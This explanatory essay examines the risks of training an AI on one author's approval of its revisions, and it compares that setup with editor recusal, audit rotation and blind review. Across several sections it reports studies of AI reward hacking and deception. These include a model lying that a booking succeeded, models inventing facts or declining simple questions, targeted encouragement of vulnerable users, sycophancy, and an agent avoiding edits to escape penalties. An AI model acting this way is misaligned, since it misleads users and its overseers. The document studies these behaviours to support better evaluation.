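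A developer can also *fine-tune* the AI, which means training it further on examples, such as the revisions that the specialist accepted. The specialist may have corrected some of these first, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to use such corrections. The developer can train the AI to write the corrected text, train it to prefer that text to its own first attempt, or penalise it for how much editing the specialist had to do.

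Another option is to fit a *reward model*, a program that predicts the judge's verdicts, and then train the AI to score highly on it. A common version gives each text a score *r* and sets the probability that the judge prefers text A to text B at

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

When two drafts have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that the specialist will prefer the first. If the first draft leads by one point, the chance is 73%. The trained model can then score millions of drafts that the specialist never sees. It also learns any consistent bias in the specialist's verdicts, because the bias looks the same as a real preference in the training data.

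Developers can also reward the AI directly for each accepted change. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

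0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the AI does best by staying silent whenever *p* is below 25%. After training with a more complicated version of this reward, Cursor's model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer that they didn't want.

That is helpful in a code editor, but it could be a problem for the guideline. Suppose the specialist has a 40% chance of accepting a better structure for the introduction, and attachment to their own version lowers it to 20%. The expected reward falls from 0.15 to −0.05, so the AI learns not to propose the new structure. The acceptance rate then goes up, and the log no longer contains the rejections that could have helped someone notice the problem.

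### Why the gap grows with selection

Choosing the best of several drafts favours good drafts, but it also favours drafts that the judge overrates. A simple model shows how much. Give each draft a judged quality and a true quality, and measure both in standard deviations from the average draft. Assume that the two are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and that the average true quality of drafts rises in a straight line with their judged quality. If the correlation is ρ, then

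expected true quality = ρ × judged quality

Suppose ρ is 0.6. The highest judged score among ten drafts averages 1.54, so that draft's expected true quality is 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92.

| Drafts to choose from | Judged gain | True gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

The specialist sees only the judged gain, so they become more over-optimistic as the number of drafts grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

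In this model, though, more selection always helps. The true gain is 60% of the judged gain no matter how many drafts there are, so the specialist would still prefer the best of 100 to the best of ten.

### When more selection makes things worse

That reassuring result depends on the correlation being as strong among the highest-scoring drafts as among ordinary ones. It can fail even when all the scores follow bell curves. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that choosing from more answers can make the chosen answer worse if the scores of wrong answers vary a lot.

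Suppose half of the AI's drafts are good and half are harmful. The specialist's scores for good drafts average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmful drafts average 0, with a standard deviation of 2, because some are obviously wrong and others look excellent. Choosing the higher-scoring of two drafts raises the chance of getting a good one from 50% to 59%, but choosing the highest-scoring of ten lowers it to 47%, and of 100 to 11%. This happens because nearly all the very highest scores go to harmful drafts that look excellent, even though good drafts score higher on average.

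*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured a similar rise and fall. A small language model answered each question up to 512 times, and a reward model picked the best answer. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues then lowered the scores of answers that looked unusual, which limited the fall on the maths problems to 1.5 points. An unusual revision that the specialist loves may likewise deserve an extra check.

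The correlation between the training reward and the true reward can also be close to zero from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with a reward for surface features of its answers. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed flat.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection increases. A developer could therefore look for the best stopping point by checking a few levels of selection, but would need a measure of true quality other than the specialist's approval.

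### Equally accurate judges, opposite faults

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models to please one reward model at a time. The judges were programs rather than people, but the study shows how much an AI can pick up from one judge's quirks. The two reward models used as judges learned from the same preference data and were equally accurate. Wang and colleagues used the average of two larger reward models as their measure of true quality.

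By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in the judge's scores did not reflect any gain in true quality. True quality levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a penalty that kept the models close to their starting point.

One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail. The AIs trained on it invented facts about non-existent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before that training. The other reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence. The AIs trained on it didn't answer 67% and 98% of simple factual questions, up from 10% and 21%, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead.

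Both reward models also failed to penalise answers that agreed with a user's mistake, but neither rewarded the agreement, and it did not become more common. If human judges behave similarly, a developer should worry less about errors the specialist misses than about errors the specialist likes. A specialist who finds firm wording reassuring encourages the AI to keep replacing "consider" with "offer".

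A reward model fitted to one author would also have little data, perhaps a few hundred verdicts. In a best-of-64 test, Wang and colleagues found that 42% of the judged gain was not real when the reward model was trained on 5,000 preference pairs. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 pairs and 17% with 80,000.

Asking the author to compare drafts may not solve this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge that compared two solutions to a maths problem was easier to exploit than one that assessed a single solution, because the comparing judge favoured solutions for reasons other than correctness.

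### Can a model recognise one person's work?

The classic evidence that models learn individual quirks concerns people who wrote training examples, not people who judged them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which paid workers wrote questions or sentences. It tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, did better when each example came with a code identifying its writer.

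| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance, but the others probably aren't. BERT could also identify the most productive writers from their text. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the top five writers in CommonsenseQA but below 0.5 for those in MNLI.

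Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was not in its training data. For all five groups of new writers, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. Some writers might write harder questions, so Geva and colleagues also tried moving 10% to 30% of one writer's examples into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They concluded that different people should write the training and test examples.

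BERT is long out of date, so these numbers are weak evidence of how well a 2026 model would generalise, but the advice still applies to an author-judge. If a developer trains an AI on the specialist's verdicts and tests it on more of them, a good result shows only that the AI has learned to please the specialist.

A person's judgments can be recognisable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained each label. After the influence of the sentences was reduced, a program could identify the annotator from a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it was given the average of 50 labels and explanations by the same annotator, it was right 96% of the time. Annotators in a second dataset, from 2025, were even easier to tell apart. A specialist who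 gave reasons for 200 verdicts would supply four batches of 50.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this kind of training affects people's judgment of an AI's work. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training an AI against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts. In the study, 35 people had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage, and 10 students had ten minutes to check each computer program.

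Training the model raised people's approval rate by 6 to 9 percentage points for answers and 14 points for programs, but barely improved correctness. People accepted 65% of wrong answers in one version of the reading task, up from 41%, and 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass the few simple tests the students wrote.

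In this study, the training signal for the reading task came from reward models fitted to the verdicts of people other than the participants. For the programming task, it depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. The study did not examine a single judge.

The result is also weaker than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, so the AI could rarely find the right answer. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could not check whether an answer was right.

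Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for one of the two reading setups and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. So the short passages can't fully explain the original result, which seems to depend on details of the setup. The researchers did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

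The dispute shows that when the author is the judge, what wins approval depends heavily on access to the evidence. If the AI can read the kidney trials and the specialist checks them, giving the correct dose is a good way to win approval. But plausible wording may work just as well if the AI has only the guideline and the specialist approves from memory.

### Users who are easy to please

Chandna and colleagues accept that training an AI on people's approval can reward it for misleading them. Carroll had helped lead an earlier study of this problem, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setup, the AI tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

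In another setup, the AI acted as a therapist, and only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. The AI learned to recognise those users from their background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some setups, but in the booking setup the AI stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

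Williams and colleagues used many simulated users and no real ones. But they point out that an AI usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. An AI trained on one specialist can learn tricks that work on that specialist in particular. Williams and colleagues expected the effects to be worse if developers trained a separate model for each user.

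Real products have since shown milder versions of the problem, again with many users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. A new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later.

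*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a subtler case in Cursor's coding agent. Part of the agent's reward depended on its edits, and it learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward. The company argues that real users also make cheating harder, since they need the code to work. A specialist who has to treat patients with the guideline similarly needs it to work, but one who only has to publish it may not.

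None of these studies trained an AI on one real person's approval, so the size of the effect when the author is the only judge is unknown. An expert may be much harder to fool than Williams and colleagues' simulated users, but an expert's particular weaknesses would also be easier to learn.

### When pleasing one person is the goal

Sometimes the goal is an AI that fits one person. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a model to imitate each of four annotators. They then trained each copy to prefer its own annotator's response to another's, while treating both responses as valid, and this made its output more recognisable as that person's. Each copy was meant to imitate one annotator, so it did not fail just because the other three would have written something else.

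The same goes for a novelist who wants help in their own voice, and to some extent for a company that relies on one expert because that person knows what its users need. If the specialist's verdicts reflect the delays at the rural clinics, an AI trained on them may learn to leave the two-week interval unchanged, something it would not learn from the average doctor's verdicts.

Even for voice, though, training can go too far. If a novelist tends to accept shorter sentences, an AI trained on those verdicts could keep shortening them until the prose reads like a parody. The AI may also have other users, and *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* points out that later users may not want the same things as the people whose edits trained the model. For example, an AI that writes just like the kidney specialist may be of little use to a heart specialist.

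### Telling the cases apart

To find out what an AI has learned, a developer can compare its revisions from before and after training. The author will probably prefer the later ones whatever the AI has learned, so the useful evidence comes from judges who had no part in the training and from outcomes the author doesn't control.

| Fresh judges' approval | Outside outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
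| Up | Better | The revisions have improved |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The AI has learned the author's voice |
| Down | Better | The AI has learned something that the author knows and the fresh judges don't |
| Up | Worse | The AI has become more convincing to people in general |
| Unchanged or down | Worse | The AI is exploiting the author's own errors |

For the guideline, an outside outcome could be whether the doses match the official drug labels, or whether clinics that follow it repeat the urine test on time. For code, it could be hidden tests or bug reports from users. Cursor tracks whether an edit stays in the codebase, which is informative when many programmers work on the code. That measure is less informative for one author's guideline, because a bad revision stays until the author notices it. Many revisions have no measurable outcome, and effects on patients could take years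 to appear.

The selection model also predicts how much a fresh judge's scores should rise. Suppose a colleague's scores for ordinary drafts correlate with the specialist's at 0.5. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, picking the specialist's favourite of ten drafts should raise the colleague's average score by 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77 standard deviations. If the score rises by only 0.2, the specialist likes the top drafts for reasons the colleague doesn't share. Those reasons could be good or bad, but the developer knows which drafts to examine.

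The fresh judges must also be independent. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on image generators, keeps the reward used in training separate from the programs used for testing. But its only human judge was one of the paper's authors, who compared images for 30 prompts.

Once a developer trains an AI on a judge's verdicts, that judge can no longer test it independently. During training, Wang and colleagues checked a random share of the AI's answers against true quality and penalised overrated ones. For the same average penalty, frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Because the true-quality scores were used in training, they needed different judges to measure the result. A developer who asks the specialist's colleague to help train the AI will likewise need someone else to test it.

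## Do the recusal and rotation rules of journals and auditors work?

When a judge has a stake in a decision, the usual remedy is to bring in someone else. A journal editor who submits a paper to their own journal should let a colleague handle it (*recusal*). An accountant who has audited a company for several years has to hand the job to a successor (*rotation*). Researchers have studied both rules a good deal, but their findings concern editors and auditors, so they apply only partly to the kidney specialist.

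### No one should judge their own case

Recusal is based on the legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, or "no one should be judge in their own case". The maxim goes back to Roman law, and one of its most famous uses in England was in Bonham's Case of 1610. A college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that this made the college's officers both judges and parties.

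In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, Vermeule (2012) calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case "an exaggerated and misleading half-truth". American law often breaks it. Members of Congress set their own salaries, and a federal judge who is asked to step aside for bias normally rules on the request.

In the early rounds of local tennis tournaments, players call their own lines because the organisers can't afford a referee for every match. Each player has some reason to be fair, since the opponent is calling lines too and could retaliate. Vermeule notes that this works less well near the end of a match, when there is little time left to retaliate. An author judging an AI's revisions doesn't have even this check, because the AI doesn't get to judge anything in return.

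In other cases the reason is that the first judge already knows the background, which a second judge would have to learn. More generally, the people with the most at stake in a decision have the most reason to learn about it, so a rule that removes them also removes their knowledge, such as the specialist's memory of the nine-day lab delay. Sometimes nobody impartial is available, so the maxim can't determine who should decide.

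Vermeule advises asking whether one more precaution would do more good than harm, given those already in place. The best precaution may let the same people decide but change something else. For example, each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote. Similarly, the specialist could keep the final say on wording but need a colleague's signature for any change to a dose.

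Extra scrutiny can also make an interested judge overcorrect. At the US Constitutional Convention, Roger Sherman worried that members of Congress would set their salaries too low rather than too high. A specialist who knows that colleagues suspect them of defensiveness might likewise accept revisions that deserve rejection.

### What journals ask of their editors

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, allows editors to publish in their own journals. It asks the journal to have a procedure that keeps the handling of the paper independent of the editor who wrote it, and recommends publishing a note that describes the process.

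The main difficulty is finding someone independent. One journal told COPE that its editor-in-chief had submitted a paper with almost the whole editorial board as co-authors. The COPE members who replied said that a co-author should take no part in choosing reviewers or making decisions. They added that if an editor had already helped review their own published paper, the journal would need to have it reviewed again and might have to correct or retract it.

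In another COPE case, the editor of a journal about one form of treatment was also a leading researcher in it, and no other journal was a good alternative. He had noticed that even choosing the outside reviewers gave him a conflict of interest. COPE suggested letting an associate editor run the whole process. Removing his name from the paper would not have helped, because any reviewer in such a small field would have known who wrote it. (Whether hiding authorship works in general is a separate question.)

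*Editors publishing in their own journals* (Helgesson, Radun and colleagues, 2022) describes slightly different rules from other bodies. The World Association of Medical Editors wants the editor to stay out of both the discussion of the paper and the decision. The Council of Science Editors says editors should submit to their own journal only if they can't see who the reviewers are or open the records. Helgesson and colleagues go further and recommend that chief editors, and perhaps associate editors, not publish research in their own journals at all. They think this would do little harm where other suitable journals exist.

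Few editors would agree to be banned from publishing in their own journals. Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues (2020), in *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*, asked editors in five fields how often an editor should publish original research in a journal they edit. Of those who gave a clear answer, 79% described conditions under which any editor could do so, 8% ruled it out for the lead editor, and 13% ruled it out for every editor. Many thought a ban would be unfair, would deter good researchers from becoming editors, and would punish their co-authors. One called editing a "thankless task" that a ban would make even less attractive.

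These are reasonable points, but the editors were partly judging their own case, because the rule would bind them. Only about a fifth of the editors invited took the survey, and the rest may have had different views.

Some journals have no written rule. Nourmand, Swed and colleagues checked the author guidelines of 19 dental journals and found no mention in any of them of papers by editorial board members (*Editors-in-chief publishing in dental journals*, 2024).

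### How often editors publish in their own journals

In *Gender inequality and self-publication are common among academic editors*, Liu, Holme and colleagues (2023) followed about 13,000 editors of journals owned by the publisher Elsevier for up to five years after they took the job. The study left out editorials, which editors write as part of their duties.

| Share of own papers published in the journal they edit | All editors | Editors-in-chief |
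|---|---|---|
| At least one-tenth | 24% | 32% |
| At least one-fifth | 12% | 19% |
| At least one-third | 6% | 11% |

People often become editors of a journal because they already publish in it, so Liu and colleagues also matched editors with similar scientists who had published in the same journal at about the same rate before the editors took office. Afterward, the editors who published in their own journals most often did so at a much higher rate than their matches. They also exceeded the average for colleagues on the same board, which makes the journal's culture a less likely explanation.

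Nguyen and Rubin found in *Psychiatry Editor in Chiefs' Publishing Practices in Their Own Journals* that chief editors of psychiatry journals published research and review articles in their own journals 128% more often while in office than before. The increase was 24% for editors of general medical journals. But four of the 25 psychiatry editors accounted for most of the difference between the two groups.

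Helgesson and colleagues systematically reviewed 15 studies, which had very mixed results. In one study of dental journals, the share of articles written by a journal's own editors ranged from about 4% to 50%. Many of the studies did not account for when people became editors, and some counted editorials as research. One of the better-designed studies examined five urology journals that changed their boards in 2006. Overall, the 65 new board members published the same share of their papers in the journals they joined before and after joining, but the share rose from 20% to 36% at one journal and fell from 80% to 30% at another.

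### Why this isn't proof of favouritism

All these studies count published papers, and the number published depends on two things:

papers published = papers submitted × acceptance rate

Suppose a researcher sends a journal four papers a year and it accepts half of them. After the researcher becomes its editor, the journal publishes four of their papers a year instead of two. The journal may now be accepting everything they send, which would look like favouritism, or they may be sending eight papers a year and facing the same standard as before. An outsider can't tell which without knowing how many of their papers the journal rejected.

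Editors could have good reasons to submit more papers to their own journals. Liu and colleagues mention that a niche field may have few other journals, and that an established scientist may send their best work to a young journal to help its reputation. Even a higher acceptance rate would not prove bias, since journals choose productive researchers as editors and their papers may be better. Helgesson and colleagues concluded that the studies they reviewed do not show widespread bias in favour of editors. Many of those studies were weak, so they don't rule it out.

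An author's log of verdicts on an AI's revisions does at least include the rejections, though it still can't show which revisions were good.

### Faster acceptance

Speed might be better evidence, because a careful review takes time. Times Higher Education's *'Nepotistic' journals fast-track hyperprolific authors* describes a 2021 study of biomedical journals in which one person had written an unusually large share of the papers. Those papers came out three weeks faster than others on average. Helgesson and colleagues note that the most prolific author sat on the editorial board at 60 of 98 such journals and was editor-in-chief at 25.

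*Academic favoritism at work* (Tutuncu, Yucedogru and Sarisoy, 2022) covers 16,575 papers in 68 Turkish business and economics journals, each owned by a public university. Papers with an author from the university that owned the journal were accepted 41.5 days faster. The reviewers were not supposed to know who the authors were, so Tutuncu and colleagues suspect the editors of favoritism. Most of these insiders, though, were presumably the editors' colleagues rather than editors themselves.

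*Editorial Board Membership, Time to Accept, and the Effect on the Citation Counts of Journal Articles* compared three journals and found that board members' papers were accepted significantly faster in only one. Papers that took longer to accept did not receive markedly more citations, so a quick decision isn't necessarily careless. An experienced editor also knows what the other editors want and may submit papers that need less revision.

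### Do editors actually step aside?

The best evidence on whether recusal rules change behaviour comes from a related problem, editors handling papers by their recent collaborators. Liu, AlShebli and Rahwan (2023), in *Editors handle their collaborators' submissions despite explicit policies*, examined half a million papers from six publishers, five of which tell editors to recuse themselves in such cases. At the journal *PNAS*, 10.5% of papers had a handling editor who had published with one of the authors in the previous four years.

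The researchers then looked at what happened when publishers introduced or tightened a rule.

| Change | Effect on the share of papers that broke the new rule |
|---|---|
| *PNAS*, 2011: no handling papers by collaborators from the past 2 years | Fell from 10.3% to 8.5%, then by about half a point a year |
| *PNAS*, 2014: extended to 4 years | None detected |
| PLOS, 2015: no handling papers by collaborators from the past 5 years | None detected |

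For each change, Liu and colleagues also tracked papers by people who had worked with the editor too long ago for the new rule to cover them. If something else had made editors more cautious in 2011, those papers should have become rarer too. They did not follow the same pattern, so the rule probably caused the drop. Even so, editors kept handling many papers that they should have recused themselves from under the rule. The researchers conclude that nobody was enforcing it, although publishers could use public records to check for recent collaborators.

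They also found that papers by an editor's collaborators fell into two groups, one accepted at the normal speed and the other about 43 days faster than the journal's average for that year. An average across both groups would hide this difference. Averaging could also hide the bias of an author who is fair about most of a guideline but protective of one chapter.

Guest editors, who run a single special issue of a journal, have even more freedom. *The Issue with Special Issues* (Crosetto, Gómez Barreiro and Hanson, 2026) covers more than 100,000 special issues from five publishers. Excluding editorials, guest editors wrote on average about one in seven of the papers in their own issues. As far as Crosetto and colleagues know, no publisher lets guest editors handle their own papers, so the guest editors should have recused themselves from handling all of these.

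But recusal doesn't remove every pressure. Guest editors work unpaid and bring in other authors, so a publisher has reason not to upset them by rejecting their papers. A junior doctor who takes over the specialist's decisions might be just as reluctant to overrule the person who writes their references.

Some publishers therefore add a cap, the kind of precaution Vermeule recommends. Frontiers allows guest editors to write up to 30% of an issue, and the *Philosophical Transactions* journals allow them two papers. In late 2023 an index of open-access journals threatened to remove any journal whose guest editors wrote more than 25% of a special issue. The share of papers by guest editors has since been a little below its 2020–21 peak, and Crosetto and colleagues found that the best predictor of a low share seemed to be a clear rule that the publisher enforced. That is only a correlation, but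 it fits the *PNAS* result. A cap is also easy to check, because anyone can count the papers.

### The self-review threat

The international code of ethics for accountants lists the *self-review threat* as one of several threats to an auditor's objectivity. This is the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment, made by them or by someone else at their firm, when their present work relies on it. For example, a firm that estimates the value of a client's factory and then audits accounts containing that estimate is unlikely to look very hard for its own mistakes. For listed companies and other clients of public importance, the code bars an auditing firm from providing a service that might create this threat.

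The code treats long acquaintance as a different problem, the *familiarity threat*. An auditor who has worked with the same managers for years may come to trust them too much, even if the auditor prepared none of the accounts. Rotation is meant to deal with this.

In the United States, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the partner in charge of a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews it must both leave after five years in a row and stay away for five years. Their firm can keep the client indefinitely. Since 2016, the European Union has also generally required the firm to give up a listed company after ten years, although member states can allow up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit.

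Whether the partner or the firm rotates matters because a new partner inherits the firm's files and often much of its team, while a new firm has to learn about the company almost from scratch.

### Does rotation improve audits?

A simple comparison of new auditors with old ones would be misleading, because auditors may leave troubled clients and companies may dismiss strict auditors. Compulsory rotation helps researchers with this problem because the change happens on a fixed schedule.

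Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether an audit was any good. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used unusual data from China that showed companies' profits before and after the audit, so they could see when an auditor had made a company change its figures. These changes were more common in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

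The departing partner likely asked for more changes in the last year because a successor would soon be reading the files. If so, rotation has some of its benefit before the new partner takes over. A new partner might ask for unnecessary changes out of ignorance, but that can't explain the increase in the last year, when the departing partner knew the company well.

American results are weaker. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) found no change in how often companies misstated their accounts after a new partner arrived. But companies discovered and corrected more old misstatements, which suggests that the new partners noticed things their predecessors had missed. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used the American audit regulator's own data. It found that, on average, audit quality did not decline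 as partners stayed longer, and it found little sign that bringing in a new partner improved it.

Changing the whole firm has greater drawbacks. Italy required this long before the rest of the EU, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied the results in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* New firms spent about 17% more hours than normal on the first year's audit, but the quality of the audited earnings was still lower in the first three years than later in the firm's term. The extra hours evidently did not make up for losing the old firm's knowledge of the client.

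Rotating audit partners seems to help a little or not at all, and rotating firms can make audits worse for a while. The case for rotation is therefore weaker than the laws requiring it suggest, at least where auditors already have detailed standards to follow and regulators who inspect their work. An author who is the only judge of an AI's revisions has neither standards nor inspectors, so a fresh look might find more than it does in audits, though audit studies can't show whether it would.

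### Recusal for an author

If recusal applied to an AI's revisions, the specialist would explain what a passage is for but not cast the deciding vote. An editor who submits to their own journal is in roughly this position, since they can still answer the reviewers' criticisms as any author would. Excluding the specialist from the discussion altogether would defeat the purpose of the two-week interval.

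The explanation can also become a way to win the argument. To limit this, a colleague could judge each revision before reading the specialist's note and again afterwards. Suppose the colleague first accepts the one-week interval, then rejects it after reading about the lab delay. The note has supplied a fact that the colleague can check. But if the colleague changes the verdict after reading only that the specialist feels strongly about the introduction, the specialist is still deciding, though less openly.

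The *PNAS* result suggests that asking the specialist to step aside won't be enough. An editing tool could enforce the rule by sending certain revisions straight to the colleague and leaving minor ones, such as comma changes, to the specialist. It would make sense to start with large changes to finished chapters, where authors seem most likely to defend their own version, and with changes to doses or to the strength of a recommendation, where a mistake does the most harm.

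### Rotation for an author

Rotation would mean passing the judge's role to someone else after a set number of revisions. The first handover, from the specialist to a colleague, removes the self-review threat because the new judge is not the author. Later handovers, from one colleague to another, only address the judge's familiarity with the AI and its habits. The audit studies are about this second kind of change, so their modest results are little evidence of what the first handover would do.

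How much work rotation adds depends mostly on how long a new judge takes to learn the material. Suppose a colleague needs five hours to learn the guideline and then three minutes for each revision. Judging 200 revisions takes ten hours, so a handover every 200 revisions adds 50% to the work, and one every 1,000 adds 10%. Rotation therefore doesn't suit one short guideline well, but it is more practical for a large codebase or for a developer who collects verdicts for years.

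The outgoing and incoming judges should both judge some of the same revisions, without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose that out of 40 shared revisions, the outgoing judge accepts 30 and the incoming judge accepts 22. When the acceptance rate later drops from 75% to 55%, the developer will know that the new judge's standard could explain the whole drop. Without the overlap, it would look as if the AI had got worse. An estimate from only 40 revisions is rough, but much better than none.

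Two of the audit findings suggest easy additions. Departing partners in China seem to have become stricter when they expected a successor, so the specialist should know from the start that someone will reread a sample of their decisions. That sample should include revisions that went into the guideline long ago, because new American partners helped uncover old mistakes.

### An author can gain from either verdict

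An editor who submits a paper to their own journal wants it accepted, so any bias would be toward acceptance. A journal can therefore concentrate on the editor's accepted papers, and a cap on their number makes sense.

An author judging an AI's revisions can gain from accepting or rejecting them. Rejecting a revision protects their wording and spares them from admitting a mistake. Accepting it may help them meet a deadline or please an employer who has paid for the AI. A cap on rejections would help when an author is too defensive, but it would also encourage authors who already accept revisions carelessly.

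For the same reason, a colleague who hears only appeals against rejections would miss the harmful revisions that the judge accepted. In the invented example, there were 20 of these for Judge A and 32 for Judge B. The colleague needs to look at some of the accepted revisions too.

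## Does hiding who wrote which version help?

The colleague who rechecks the specialist's decisions can be biased too. Knowing that a respected specialist wrote one version and an AI wrote the other may sway them before they read either. The usual remedy is *blind review*, in which judges don't know who or what produced each version.

Hiding who wrote which version is least likely to work on the author, who also has the most reason to be biased. A specialist who wrote "repeat the test after two weeks" will recognise the sentence whatever the tester removes from the page.

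In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Zindulka, Goller and colleagues tested how well people remember whether an idea or sentence came from them or from a chatbot. They had 184 people think up solutions to problems such as plastic waste and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. About a week later, people correctly said they had written the sentence about 92% of the time when they had done both steps alone. When the chatbot had supplied only the idea or only the sentence, they were right about who wrote the sentence roughly 80% of the time. They were much worse at remembering where ideas came from. When the chatbot had suggested the idea and the person had written the sentence, they credited the chatbot with the idea only 38% of the time.

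The specialist probably remembers a guideline better than the participants remembered single sentences, and seeing the two versions side by side makes the original easier to spot. But after several rounds of accepted revisions, the guideline mixes the specialist's writing with the AI's, and that kind of mixture confused the participants most. Blinding the specialist might then partly work. The tester shouldn't rely on the specialist to say whether it has worked, because the participants also overestimated their accuracy.

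### Three things to hide

A tester can try to hide three facts from a judge:

- **Which version is the original.** The specialist usually knows. A colleague who has never read the guideline doesn't.
- **Whether a person or an AI proposed the change.** Even the specialist may not know this if some of the revisions come from human editors.
- **What the first judge decided.** The estate agents' valuations followed the asking price, and a colleague's verdict could follow the specialist's in the same way. The two judges would then agree without having checked each other.

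If the tester sends the colleague only the revisions that the specialist rejected, the colleague can work out every verdict, even if the tester has deleted the verdicts from the file. Mixing in accepted revisions, which also need checking, prevents this.

### How to run a blind comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Put both versions in the same format, without tracked changes or comments, and make the spelling consistent. Many of the people in Zindulka and colleagues' study said they had used clues such as tone, grammar, and British or American spelling.
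2. Randomise which version comes first. Otherwise, a judge who tends to pick the first version could look like one who favours the original.
3. Mix the AI's revisions with revisions by human editors. If every revision comes from the AI, the judge has nothing to guess.
4. Include some pairs of equal quality, to show which version the judge picks when there is no good reason to prefer either.
5. Record the verdict, and only then ask the judge which version is the original and whether a person or an AI wrote the other one.

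Someone other than the judge has to keep the list of who wrote what. Similarly, the publisher Wiley has authors of papers declare their use of AI in a cover letter that only the editors see, according to Li's *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026).

A test that doesn't need the author's own knowledge can avoid the recognition problem entirely. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 expert writers compared human and AI passages with the same content. The researchers didn't tell the writers which was which or give them their own work to judge.

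### Forty pairs of equal quality

Suppose the tester finds 40 passages where a rewording changes nothing important and two outside doctors see no reason to prefer either version. The specialist picks the original 32 times, while an indifferent specialist would pick it about 20 times.

The specialist picked the original 32 times out of 40, or 80% of the time. Random choices would favor the original that often about once in 11,000 attempts, so the preference is almost certainly real. Its size is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 65% to 90%.

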